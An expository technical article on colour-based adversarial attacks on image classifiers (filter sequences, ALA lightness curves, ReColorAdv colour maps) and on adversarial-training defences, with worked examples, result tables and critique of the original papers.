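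Baia and colleagues tuned the sequences on 200 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the other 9,800. With five filters, the best sequence changed a small convolutional network's label on 63.8% of the test images. This rate counts any changed label, even on images the network had originally got wrong. The detector caught only 3.4% of the successful attacks, probably because filters, like hue shifts, add little of the fine noise that simplification removes.

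A sequence could use each filter only once, so every five-filter sequence contained all five filters, and the search chose only their order and settings. One of the five, Gingham, adds a soft white glow that draws attention to the centre of the picture. Because this effect depends on position, it falls outside the strict definition of global recolouring, and it may have caused some of the errors.

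Baia, Milani and Poggioni attacked the same network with longer filter sequences in *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks*. Success on the test images was 71.9% with five filters, 78.6% with six and 79.5% with seven, and an eighth gave no improvement. To keep the pictures attractive, they also trained a neural network to reconstruct unaltered images, expecting it to reconstruct heavily filtered ones badly. This check missed some obvious damage, and several images that fooled the classifier looked dull and "sandblasted". Fooling a network on almost 80% of images with one fixed sequence is a strong result, but part of that success may come from pictures that have lost visible detail.

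### Changing lightness alone

ALA applies a curve like ACE's to lightness only. It converts the image to LAB, a colour space that, like CIELUV, has one coordinate for lightness and two for colour. It then changes the lightness coordinate with a 64-piece curve and converts the result back to RGB.

The attack changed ResNet50's label on 84.3% of 3,000 ImageNet photographs when its curve started from the original tones and could only rise. *ALA* attributes the failures to the rule that lighter pixels must stay lighter, and the final attack drops this rule. Parameters can then be negative, which makes part of the curve fall. For example, parameters of (0.5, −0.2, 0.4, 0.3) raise a lightness of 0.25 to 0.5 and lower a lightness of 0.5 to 0.3, so the two tones swap order. The final attack also starts from random parameters between −0.2 and 0.8, so about a fifth of the pieces initially slope downwards.

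Two constraints limit the damage to the image. The range constraint keeps every new lightness between the darkest and lightest values in the original. The distribution constraint favours steep pieces of the curve, whether rising or falling, because flat pieces give large areas the same lightness. The table shows the effect of each change, with all images made to fool ResNet50.

| Version of the attack | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | MobileNet-v2 |
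|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve | 84.3% | 11.6% | 24.4% | 24.1% |
| Rising curve, random start | 85.6% | 16.8% | 30.3% | 31.9% |
| Curve may fall | 94.2% | 15.1% | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Curve may fall, random start | 99.0% | 44.8% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| Same, with both constraints | 97.5% | 28.6% | 44.1% | 43.4% |

In the same experiments, ACE fooled ResNet50 on 96.8% of images, about as often as the final ALA. ACE transferred better, with success rates of 41.0%, 61.7% and 58.0% on the other three networks. ALA transferred less well because of its constraints, since the unconstrained version did slightly better than ACE on all three.

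The rising curve is the better test of ordinary changes in exposure and contrast, and its 84.3% success rate is still high. The argument for letting the curve fall is that real lighting often changes which parts of a scene are light and which are dark. For example, moving a lamp can make a dark wall brighter than a pale one. But the lamp does this by lighting one place more than another, while a curve treats every pixel of the same lightness identically. A falling section of the curve also reverses the gentle shading on a cheek or a vase, which a new lamp would rarely do.

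The evidence that the final images look natural comes mainly from automatic measures. One of these, NIQE, scores an image without comparing it to the original, and lower scores mean better quality. For attacks on ResNet50, ALA averaged 28.6 and ACE 41.6. Baia and colleagues tried NIQE for their filter sequences but abandoned it because its scores did not clearly track how much the images had been altered.

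*ALA* also describes a physical test with 50 objects. The experimenters photographed each object, ran a simpler version of the attack with 16 pieces, and arranged real lights to imitate the adversarial image. The new photographs fooled the network for 80% of the objects. Real lights are uneven, so this is evidence about lighting in general more than about a single tone curve. It would be more convincing if compared with the network's failure rate under lights arranged without guidance from the attack.

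Fine-tuning ResNet50 on a mixture of 6,000 ALA images and ordinary photographs raised its accuracy from 58.9% to 62.0% on a separate set of images with altered lightness. The gain is small, but ALA did not generate these test images, so the network had learned something about lightness beyond ALA's own curves.

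## ReColorAdv: a learned map from old colours to new ones

A tone curve works on one channel at a time, so it changes a red value of 0.8 by the same amount in an orange pixel and a pink one. ReColorAdv uses a colour map that depends on all three channels together, so it can lighten the orange while darkening the pink. It stores this map on a grid of colours and adjusts the stored values using gradients.

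### From an old colour to a new one

For each image, the program does the following:

1. Convert the image from RGB to the chosen colour space, usually CIELUV, and rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1.
2. Look up every pixel's old colour on the grid and give the pixel the new one.
3. Convert the result back to RGB, run the classifier and calculate the loss.
4. Work out how a tiny change in each number on the grid would affect the loss, and move each number a small step in the direction that lowers it.
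5. If a stored colour has moved past its limit, put it back at the limit. Then return to step 2.

After 300 rounds, the program keeps the recoloured image from the round with the lowest loss.

In RGB the grid has 25 values each of red, green and blue, which makes 15,625 points. If each point stores its own colour, the picture doesn't change.

Most colours in a photograph fall between grid points, so the program has to interpolate. Along a single axis, suppose the grid has points at 0.4 and 0.5, which store 0.46 and 0.52. An old value of 0.43 is 30% of the way from the first point to the second, so its new value is

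0.7 × 0.46 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.478

In three dimensions, a colour lies inside a small cube with a grid point at each of its eight corners. Trilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the eight stored colours. Each corner's weight is the product of three single-axis weights, and the eight weights add up to 1. On the RGB grid, the orange-brown pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) is 20% of the way across its cube in red, 60% in green and 80% in blue. The nearest corner is at the low end for red and the high end for green and blue, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384. The opposite corner has a weight of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.016.

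These weights also make the gradient easy to calculate. Raising the red number at the nearest corner by 0.01 raises the pixel's new red by 0.00384. To find the gradient for a grid point, the program takes each pixel whose colour lies in the surrounding cubes, multiplies the gradient at that pixel by the grid point's weight for it, and adds up the results. A grid point with no pixels in those cubes has no effect on the classifier. The 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image can use at most 8,192 of the 15,625 grid points, and usually use far fewer because many pixels have similar colours.

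### The objective and the search

ReColorAdv looks for the colour map f that minimises

L(f, x) + λ Σ ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h)‖

subject to

|f(g)ᵢ − gᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every grid point g and each colour coordinate i = 1, 2, 3

L(f, x) is the margin loss for the recoloured image. Laidlaw and Feizi take it from Carlini and Wagner, who defined it for targeted attacks. An untargeted attack needs the opposite sign because it must lower the true class's logit rather than raise a chosen one.

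The second term is the smoothness penalty, with λ = 0.05. For every grid point g and each of its neighbours h, the sum compares how far and in which direction the two colours have moved, and adds nothing if they have moved identically. A strict limit on smoothness would be hard to enforce, because the permitted range for each colour would depend on how its neighbours had moved.

The bound εᵢ is easier to enforce, since the program can clip each number separately. In RGB the bound is 0.1, or about 25/255, three times the usual additive limit. The orange-brown pixel could become a red (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) or a mustard (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), but never blue. In CIELUV the bound is 0.06 on the rescaled coordinates, which is 6 units of lightness and 12 units of U or V. (The paper's appendix gives 3 units for U and V, which doesn't match its rescaling formula.) Colours between the grid points also stay within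 the bound, because each moves by a weighted average of the movements at the eight grid points around it.

The attack uses Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its slopes. With a learning rate of 0.001, a stored number typically moves by up to about 0.001 per step, whether its slope is steep or shallow. Reaching the bound therefore takes about 60 steps in CIELUV and 100 in RGB.

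### Hue shifts, gains and negatives as special cases

Several of the simpler attacks are functional attacks, since their formulas use only a pixel's old colour and constants shared by the whole image:

| Recolouring | Function applied to every pixel |
|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | f(h, s, v) = (h + δH, s + δS, v) |
| Gain and offset | f(x) = αx + β in each channel |
| Inversion | f(x) = 1 − x in each channel |

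A colour grid can store all three rules. For inversion, each grid point stores its inverted colour, and interpolation between the points is exact because the formula is linear. Interpolation is also exact for gains and offsets, as long as no values clip. A hue shift changes RGB values in a more complicated way, so an RGB grid can only approximate it between points.

However, the bound rules out large gains, large hue rotations and inversion. With a limit of 0.1 per channel, a gain that multiplies all values by the same factor must stay between 0.9 and 1.1, or white would move too far. The hue of pure red can rotate by only 6 degrees, since a 60-degree rotation takes its green channel from 0 to 1. Inversion turns black into white, a change of ten times the limit.

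One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published it, took ReColorAdv to be adjusting each channel independently and asked how much stronger a joint map would be. An appendix to the paper tests a restricted version that gives each channel its own function:

(R, G, B) → (f₁(R), f₂(G), f₃(B))

The restricted attack is much like three separate tone curves. If each function kept 25 points, it would need 75 parameters, compared with 46,875 for the full colour grid. In RGB, the restricted attack lowered an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 9.3%, compared with 8.2% for the full map. The difference was larger in CIELUV, where accuracy fell to 8.4% with the restricted attack and 4.4% with the full map. Most of the damage to an undefended network therefore doesn't require the full flexibility of ReColorAdv.

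### Results on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked versions of ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, that were trained in different ways. TRADES, a defence designed for additive attacks, trains the network to label images correctly and penalises differences between its predictions for an image and for an attacked copy. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 300 steps, with an additive limit of 8/255.

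| Training | Original images | ReColorAdv in CIELUV | ReColorAdv in RGB | Additive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.2 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| On ReColorAdv (CIELUV) | 88.7 | 45.8 | 43.5 | 5.7 |
| On additive attacks | 84.8 | 50.6 | 74.9 | 30.6 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 81.3 | 53.6 |

ReColorAdv in CIELUV made the normal network misclassify about 97% of the images it had labelled correctly. (The preprint gave the accuracy under attack as 5.3%.) The additive attack made it misclassify all of them, with changes a third as large as the RGB version of ReColorAdv allows. ReColorAdv is weaker despite its larger changes because it can't choose the change at each pixel separately.

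Networks trained on additive attacks kept more accuracy under ReColorAdv than the network trained on ReColorAdv itself. The 2018 hue search, by contrast, reduced an additively trained network to 8.4% accuracy. ReColorAdv makes smaller colour changes, which are closer to those that additive training prepares a network for. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that ReColorAdv and additive attacks both change pixel values in place. Training on StAdv, which instead moves pixels short distances along a smooth flow, left only 8.0% accuracy under ReColorAdv.

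Architecture may also have helped TRADES. The captions to the example images describe the TRADES network as a WideResNet, which has more channels per layer, although the main experiments use ResNet-32. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between the two networks trained on ReColorAdv and on additive attacks.

The number of search steps matters more for defended networks. Going from 100 steps to 300 lowered the normal network's accuracy under ReColorAdv in CIELUV from 4.4% to 3.0%. The ReColorAdv-trained network fell from 50.2% to 45.8%, the additively trained one from 55.4% to 50.6%, and TRADES from 64.8% to 59.2%. At roughly 0.001 per step, the search can move a colour to its bound in 100 steps but has few steps left to try another direction. The experiments stop at 300 steps, and a longer search might lower accuracy further.

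### ImageNet and later tests

The original paper shows ImageNet photographs that ReColorAdv altered to fool Inception-v4, but it doesn't report the network's accuracy under attack, so readers can't tell how often the attack fails. The released code, *ReColorAdv*, includes a script that runs the attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, so users can measure the result themselves.

In their comparison with tone curves, Zhao and colleagues measured a 79.3% success rate for ReColorAdv against Inception-v3 at the original limits. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested the attack more fully in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, and ran ReColorAdv for 200 steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

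| Training | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv | ImageNet-100, original | ImageNet-100, ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.8 | 0.4 | 89.1 | 2.4 |
| On additive attacks (L∞) | 86.8 | 54.5 | 81.7 | 37.5 |
| On ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 65.0 | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| Perceptual (self-bounded) | 82.4 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 45.1 |

Normal networks did about as badly on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100 as on CIFAR-10. But the ranking of the defences changed, and training on ReColorAdv now protected against that attack better than additive training did, by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet-100. Ordinary accuracy changed little with this training, falling by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and rising by 1 point on ImageNet-100.

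Several differences could explain the change. In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi took a normally trained network and trained it for another 50 epochs (passes through the data) on an equal mix of original and attacked images. The 2020 networks were much larger and trained for about twice as long. The later test also used fewer steps, although going from 100 steps to 300 had lowered the 2019 networks' scores by only about 5 points.

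The perceptual network in the last row was not trained on ReColorAdv. It was trained on adversarial images within a fixed distance of the original, as measured by the network's own internal features. Its accuracy under ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10 was still higher than that of the network trained on the attack, at 71.0% compared with 65.0%. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that its training had covered a wider range of changes. To check, they trained another network on ReColorAdv with doubled bounds and tested it at the normal ones. Its accuracy under attack was 81.2%, and it still labelled 92.0% of the original images correctly.

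The 45.8% from 2019 is therefore a poor guide to how well training can defend against ReColorAdv. A defender who knows about the attack can remove most of its effect with little downside, but the protection is narrow. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 65.0% accuracy under ReColorAdv kept 8.5% under additive attacks with a limit of 8/255 and none under StAdv. The ImageNet-100 network kept at most 0.2% under any of four other attacks.

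Protection also weakens when the attacker uses looser limits than the defender trained on. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on ReColorAdv with a bound of 0.04 and tested it with a bound of 0.06 and 100 steps. Accuracy was 21.75%, and it rose to 66.02% with a training penalty that keeps the network's internal features similar across attacked copies of the same image. The penalty also raised accuracy against an additive attack that the network hadn't trained on, but only from 3.07% to 20.03%.

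Later researchers have mostly used ReColorAdv alongside other attacks, to test whether a method works on more than one kind of change. *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021) applied ReColorAdv, both in its original form and under new limits, to an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 and to STL-10, another photograph collection. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) used it as one of several attacks to study defences that retrain as new threats appear.

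### Why two kinds of change reach further together

A network that resists ReColorAdv and additive attacks separately may still fail when an attacker uses both on the same image. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that, for grey images that aren't too dark, the combination can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. In their theorem, the additive attack can change each pixel by at most ε₁, and the functional attack can multiply the whole image by any factor between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁.

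Take an additive limit of 0.03, a gain between 0.9 and 1.1, and an image with two pixels, (0.5, 0.8). The proof constructs a new image and then rules out each attack in turn:

1. Multiply both pixels by 0.9, which gives (0.45, 0.72).
2. Add 0.03 to the first pixel, which gives (0.48, 0.72). Both changes are within their limits, so the combined attack can produce this image.
3. Try the additive attack alone. It would have to lower the second pixel from 0.8 to 0.72, a change of 0.08, which is more than 0.03.
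4. Try the gain alone. Only a gain of 0.9 takes the second pixel from 0.8 to 0.72, but the same gain takes the first pixel to 0.45 instead of 0.48.

With letters in place of numbers, the new image is

((1 − ε₂)x₁ + ε₁, (1 − ε₂)x₂, …, (1 − ε₂)xₙ)

where x₂ is a pixel brighter than ε₁/ε₂. Darkening moves it by ε₂x₂, which is more than ε₁, so the additive attack can't reach the new value. The gain needed for the second pixel leaves the first one too dark by exactly ε₁.

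The brightness condition is needed because a gain hardly changes dark pixels. With these limits, the threshold is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. If the second pixel were 0.2, darkening it by 10% would change it by only 0.02, which the additive attack could do alone.

The combined attack can also produce any image that either attack can produce alone, by using a gain of 1 or adding nothing. Its set of possible images is therefore strictly larger than the union of the other two sets.

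Laidlaw and Feizi state the theorem for a set of starting images, but their proof considers only one of them. If the set also contained (0.45, 0.72), an additive attack could start there and reach (0.48, 0.72). This gap doesn't matter to an attacker with only one photograph to alter.

### Combined attacks on trained networks

The theorem concerns which images are possible and does not guarantee that any of the extra ones fool a classifier. To test this, Laidlaw and Feizi applied several attacks in sequence to each CIFAR-10 image and optimised all their parameters together. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 300 steps, with ReColorAdv in CIELUV.

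| Attack | TRADES | Trained on additive attacks | Trained on all three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 84.8 | 88.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 59.2 | 50.6 | 17.2 |
| Additive | 53.6 | 30.6 | 7.3 |
| StAdv | 26.6 | 16.0 | 3.5 |
| ReColorAdv + additive | 22.0 | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| StAdv + additive | 8.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| All three | 5.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The TRADES network's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 59.2% under ReColorAdv, 53.6% under the additive attack and 22.0% under the two together. It is fairer to compare the combined attack with running the two separately and keeping whichever works on each image. Even if the two never fooled the network on the same image, separate attacks would still leave its accuracy at 84.4 − 25.2 − 30.8 = 28.4%. At least 6.4% of the test images must therefore have survived each attack alone but not both together. The theorem makes such cases plausible, although the separate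 searches may also have missed some harmful images within their own limits.

ReColorAdv adds less once an attacker is already using StAdv. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the additive attack was usually stronger when combined with StAdv than with ReColorAdv, and that adding ReColorAdv to the StAdv combination made little difference. The published figures largely support this. Adding ReColorAdv lowered accuracy from 8.6% to 5.7% for TRADES and from 2.7% to 2.2% for the additively trained network. A second reviewer also thought the attack was weak but suggested that its less visible changes might compensate, and was satisfied by the authors' reply. The meta-reviewer, who weighs the individual reviews, also considered the concern about strength settled.

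Training on combined attacks worked surprisingly badly. Under ReColorAdv and the additive attack together, the network trained on all three attacks kept only 5.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% for the network trained on additive attacks alone. The network trained on all three had kept 15.4% when the test used 100 steps. A network trained on just this pair of attacks fell from 14.9% in the 100-step test to 5.2%.

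The training attacks also used 100 steps, so these networks had apparently learned to withstand attacks that stopped before they had finished optimising. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that combined attacks need more steps because they have more parameters to optimise, which means that training against them takes more computation. TRADES lost a smaller share of its accuracy, which fell from 29.0% to 22.0% between 100 and 300 steps.

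Laidlaw and colleagues had more success when they trained a CIFAR-10 network on the average loss from four separate attacks: ReColorAdv, StAdv and two additive attacks with different distance limits. The network kept 64.8% accuracy under ReColorAdv, 39.9% under the additive attack with a limit of 8/255 and 20.3% under StAdv. But it withstood all four attacks, run one at a time, on only 14.7% of the images, and an attacker who combined them on a single image could probably lower that figure further.

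## How bounds, smoothness and grid size limit a learned colour map

A colour grid with tens of thousands of adjustable numbers could easily scramble a picture. ReColorAdv limits this by bounding how far each stored colour can move, penalising different movements of neighbouring colours, and using a grid coarse enough that similar colours depend on the same stored values.

### A bound at the grid points covers the colours between them

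The program clips colours only at the grid points, but almost every pixel falls between them. A colour c inside one of the grid's small cubes gets the new colour

f(c) = w₁f(g₁) + … + w₈f(g₈)

where g₁ to g₈ are the corners of the cube, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The same weights applied to the corners' old colours give c itself, so c = w₁g₁ + … + w₈g₈. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

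f(c) − c = w₁(f(g₁) − g₁) + … + w₈(f(g₈) − g₈)

The movement of c is therefore a weighted average of the eight corner movements. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so if no corner moves by more than 0.1 in red, neither does c.

In the earlier one-axis example, the grid points at 0.4 and 0.5 stored 0.46 and 0.52, so they moved by 0.06 and 0.02. The value 0.43 moves by 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.048, which takes it to 0.478, as before.

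Zhao and colleagues criticise ReColorAdv for defining its colour changes in one space and limiting them in another, which they say prevents a systematic study of robustness. This criticism is reasonable for the smoothness penalty, whose effect on any one colour is hard to predict. It applies less well to the bound, which gives every stored colour a fixed range. The bound therefore limits the map's parameters, and the limit on pixels follows from that.

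The bound applies to each coordinate separately, so an RGB colour can move by 0.1 in all three channels at once, which is a straight-line distance of about 0.17.

### Neighbouring colours can change places

Two similar colours can move in opposite directions while each stays within the bound. With 25 grid points from 0 to 1, neighbouring points are 1/24 apart, or about 0.042. A bound of 0.1 lets two neighbours move a combined 0.2 towards each other, almost five times the original gap between them.

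Suppose the map raises a red value of 0.500 to 0.600 and lowers the next grid value, 0.542, to 0.442. This fold reverses the order of the reds between the two points and spreads them over a range almost four times as wide. In an image file with 256 levels per channel, about 11 levels of gentle shading become about 40 levels in the opposite direction, so a car door that grew slightly brighter towards the top would grow clearly darker instead.

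If the map then raises the next grid value, 0.583, to 0.683, the shading reverses direction again and rises steeply. A smooth surface would show a dark band. On the steep section, differences between similar reds become 5.8 times as large, so camera noise of two levels grows to about 12.

Laidlaw and Feizi recognised that a bound alone lets a colour map treat similar colours very differently. To prevent neighbouring grid colours from swapping, the bound would have to be below 0.021, half the gap between grid points. The attack would then be weak, since even the usual limit for additive attacks is 0.031. Keeping the bound at 0.1 would instead require a grid with no more than five points per axis. Tone curves with only positive slopes avoid the problem.

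The CIELUV grid can also fold, because its 16 lightness levels are 0.067 apart on the rescaled axis and a bound of 0.06 lets two neighbours move a combined 0.12 towards each other.

### What the smoothness penalty discourages

The smoothness penalty sums the differences between the movements of neighbouring grid points and has a weight of λ = 0.05. The next table gives its size for some simple maps on the RGB grid. The calculation treats the six nearest grid points as neighbours, counts each pair in both directions and ignores clipping at 0 and 1.

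| Colour map | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to red everywhere | 0 |
| Move a single point inside the grid by 0.1 in red | 0.06 |
| Change red from r to 0.8r + 0.1 | 12.5 |
| Add 0.1 to reds below 0.5 and subtract 0.1 from the others | 12.5 |
| Darken all three channels by 10% | 18.75 |
| Add and subtract 0.1 at alternate red levels | 300 |

The smoothness penalty is zero for a uniform tint, so only the bound limits tints. The penalty is largest for the last map in the table, which would add stripes to smooth shading.

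The two maps with a penalty of 12.5 would look very different. The first slightly reduces contrast in the red channel. The second reverses the order of the reds around 0.5, because the grid value just below 0.5 rises to 0.558 while 0.5 itself falls to 0.4. Their penalties are equal because the sizes of the differences are added without being squared, so one jump of 0.2 counts as much as 24 small steps that add up to 0.2. Squaring would penalize the gradual change much less. The unsquared penalty still discourages repeated changes of direction.

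The smoothness penalty also doesn't rule out any map. The earlier photograph of a cat has a logit margin of 1.3. The margin loss stops falling at zero, so a map that changes the label lowers the total loss only if its weighted penalty is below 1.3, which is roughly the penalty for moving 20 isolated grid points to their bounds. A photograph that the classifier labels more confidently has a larger margin, so a rougher map can still lower the total loss. The strict version that Laidlaw and Feizi first define would set a maximum difference between neighbouring grid points' movements, whatever the margin.

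The penalty also depends on grid size. On a grid with 13 points per axis, the penalty for darkening the picture by 10% is about 5 instead of 18.75, because there are fewer neighbouring points to compare. A finer grid therefore strengthens the penalty on broad changes of tone, whereas a finer tone curve weakened it in ACE. All these values assume that the program sums the terms, as the published formula does. If it averaged them, a λ of 0.05 would have almost no effect.

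Laidlaw and Feizi set λ to 0.05 in every experiment and don't report running the same attack without the penalty. Their results therefore don't show how much the penalty improves the pictures or how many successful attacks it prevents. ACE's unrealistic colours at λ = 0 suggest that it needed some restraint, but ACE had no hard bound to limit colour changes instead.

### Why a Lipschitz limit was not enough

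Mathematicians often describe a smooth function with a Lipschitz limit, which restricts how far apart it can push two inputs. For a colour map, the condition is

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ κ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of colours. With κ = 2, for instance, two colours can end up at most twice as far apart as they started. This would stop a map from turning faint noise into strong blotches.

However, the condition sets no lower limit on the distance between the new colours. A map that paints everything the same grey makes the left side zero for every pair, so it passes for any κ. Laidlaw and Feizi rejected the Lipschitz limit because it allows such maps, which remove the features that identify the object. Colour inversion also passes with κ = 1, because it leaves all distances between colours unchanged. Lowering κ below 1 doesn't help, because the condition then rules out leaving the picture unchanged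 but still allows painting it grey.

The smoothness condition compares the shifts applied to colours instead of the final colours. A constant map that turns every colour into the same grey has to lighten dark colours and darken light ones, so the shifts of any two colours differ by exactly the original distance between them. A strict limit on that difference can rule out the constant map while allowing the unchanged picture and any uniform tint.

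ReColorAdv's bound would also have prevented the extreme case. With a limit of 0.1, black can rise only to 0.1 and white can fall only to 0.9. But colours could still merge in pictures with little contrast. If all the channel values in a photograph of a white bear on snow lie between 0.8 and 0.95, the bound allows a map that turns the whole scene a single shade. The smoothness penalty makes such a map less favourable but doesn't rule it out. Merging a 5 × 5 × 5 block of neighbouring grid points into one colour would incur a penalty of at least 1.25, about the same as the cat's whole logit margin.

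### Grid size and the white car

A coarser grid makes similar colours share more of the stored values that determine how they change. Laidlaw and Feizi used 16 levels of lightness but 32 each of U and V. They found that with more levels of lightness, the attack sometimes gave very different colours to light and dark versions of the same hue. For example, a white car might turn green in bright areas and purple in shadow.

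White and grey have almost the same U and V, both close to zero, and differ mainly in lightness. The colours of a white car's bright roof and shaded door therefore lie near the line from black to white in the grid, and each grid point on that line can store its own tint. With fewer points, the map has less freedom to vary the tint with lightness.

Sixteen levels is still quite fine, with grid points 6.7 units of lightness apart on a scale where white is 100. A roof at 90 and a door at 60 are several grid points apart and share no corners, so the grid alone can't force them to take the same tint. The grid has a stronger effect on gradual shading, because two greys less than 6.7 units apart always lie in the same or adjoining cubes, so their colour changes depend on at least some of the same stored values.

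The effect of the grid on the attack's success is less clear, because the paper reports no accuracy figures for other resolutions. The white car example describes only how the pictures looked.

### Three units of chroma or twelve

The size of the CIELUV bound is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. Laidlaw and Feizi write that a bound of 0.06 corresponds to 6 units of lightness and 3 units of U and V. They give chroma the smaller limit because changes in it are usually more noticeable. But their formula for rescaling U is

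c₂ = (U + 100)/200

and the one for V has the same form. A change of 0.06 in c₂ is a change of 0.06 × 200 = 12 units in U. The 200 is no misprint, as it matches the range of roughly −100 to 100 that Wolfram gives for both coordinates in its documentation. The 3 may be an arithmetical slip, since halving 6 gives 3 and doubling it gives 12.

The instructions released with *ReColorAdv* don't mention the bound or the scaling. Those for *perceptual advex*, the code for Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi's later work on perceptual robustness, set a single bound of 0.06 for ReColorAdv on ImageNet-100. One number for all three coordinates is consistent with the formula, but it doesn't settle how the code scales U and V. The white car also fits 12 units better than 3, because a shift of 3 units would give white paint only a very faint tint. (The bound may have been different when Laidlaw and Feizi saw this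 effect.)

The two readings describe quite different attacks:

| | If the limit is 3 units | If the limit is 12 units |
|---|---|---|
| Chroma limit compared with lightness limit | Half | Double |
| Largest straight-line movement in CIELUV | About 7 units | 18 units |
| Neighbours on the U or V axis, 6.5 units apart | Can move 6 units closer but can't swap | Can move 24 units towards each other and swap |

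If 12 is right, as seems likely, the attack is least restricted in making the kind of change that Laidlaw and Feizi considered more noticeable. The code's instructions describe the ImageNet-100 settings, including the 0.06, as the "medium perceptibility bound", whereas the 2019 paper called ReColorAdv's changes imperceptible.

Another problem with the scaling is that vivid colours can fall outside the grid, which runs from −100 to 100. Pure red has a U of about 175, and even the red car, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), has a U of about 132. Laidlaw and Feizi state that the rescaled coordinates lie between 0 and 1, but don't explain how the attack treats colours outside that range. The averaging argument for the bound therefore applies only to colours inside the grid. Converting back to RGB can also alter a bounded movement. For example, no screen colour is both pink and as light as white, so if the map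 stores such a colour, the program has to replace it with one that exists.

### The same attack in other colour spaces

An appendix to the paper compares several versions of ReColorAdv on an undefended CIFAR-10 network that scored 92.3% on the original images. The results for the full CIELUV and RGB maps match the 100-step figures elsewhere in the paper, so the comparison probably used 100 steps for every version.

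| Version | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| CIELUV | 4.4% |
| CIELUV, separate function for each coordinate | 8.4% |
| RGB | 8.2% |
| RGB, separate function for each channel | 9.3% |
| RGB, separate bound for each channel | 8.4% |
| YPbPr | 2.6% |
| HSV′ | 2.1% |

YPbPr comes from video engineering and has one coordinate for brightness and two for colour differences. HSV′ arranges colours in a six-sided pyramid to avoid the jumps in slope that make ordinary HSV awkward for gradient descent. Greys lie along the pyramid's central axis and dark colours are close together near the tip, so similar colours have similar coordinates.

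YPbPr and HSV′ gave the strongest attacks, but Laidlaw and Feizi preferred CIELUV because distances in the other two spaces don't match perceived differences. The appendix doesn't give the bounds used for YPbPr and HSV′. If those bounds allowed more visible changes, that could explain the lower accuracy, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the spaces.

The comparison between RGB and CIELUV has the same weakness, although here Laidlaw and Feizi chose bounds that they judged to allow similar total change. In a photograph they show attacked in both spaces, the RGB version has bright green blotches and the CIELUV version looks more realistic. One likely reason is that changing green light alters luminance about ten times as much as an equal change in blue, yet the RGB bound limits both channels equally.

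A reviewer of Laidlaw and Feizi's paper had suggested allowing for the eye's greater sensitivity to green. The version with separate bounds therefore limits changes to 0.05 in green, 0.1 in red and 0.15 in blue. Accuracy under attack was 8.4%, compared with 8.2% for equal bounds, so halving the range for green while widening the range for blue barely weakened the attack on this network.

### How close the map comes to separate pixel changes

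The CIELUV grid stores 49,152 numbers, 16 times as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. An additive attack can change each pixel independently, but even with this many parameters, a single colour map's freedom to do so depends on how many pixels share the same grid points.

In the RGB grid, two pixels that differ by more than 0.083 in any channel share no grid points, so the bound lets them move independently. Closer colours still have considerable freedom. An additive attack with a limit of 8/255 can move two pixels 16 levels apart. Without the smoothness penalty, ReColorAdv can do the same to two pixels that start four levels apart in one channel, if they lie between the same two grid values.

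A learned colour map can't move every colour independently. Each small cube of the RGB grid contains about 1,200 colours, and the movements of its eight corners determine how all of them move. Hundreds of pixels in a smooth sky may fall within a few of these cubes, whereas an additive attack can change each pixel separately.

A flexible map can still make changes that look local. If a bird's beak contains the only yellow in the picture, changing that yellow alters only the beak. Zhao and colleagues found local colour artefacts in ReColorAdv's images, whereas ColorFool and their own tone curves produced more even colours. The ReColorAdv images had a bound of 0.18, three times the original, and the larger bound also allows much sharper folds in the map. Each photograph was 299 pixels square and contained more than five times as many numbers as the grid, so spare parameters alone can't explain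 the artefacts.

The protection that additive training gives against ReColorAdv also suggests that the colour map behaves partly like an additive attack. But the RGB version is clearly much less flexible. The additively trained network kept 74.9% accuracy against ReColorAdv in RGB and 30.6% against the additive attack. The RGB version's bound is three times the additive limit, so if it could move every pixel independently, it could produce any of the additive attack's images and, with a good enough search, do at least as much damage. Shared grid points, the smoothness penalty or an incomplete search must have prevented most of the extra damage that the wider bound would otherwise allow.

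The versions with a separate function for each coordinate are stronger evidence that the attack doesn't need local changes. In both CIELUV and RGB, they can't change only the yellow of a beak, because each function depends on a single coordinate. Yet the three CIELUV functions, which would store only 80 numbers (16 + 32 + 32) at the full grid's resolution, did most of the damage of the full map.

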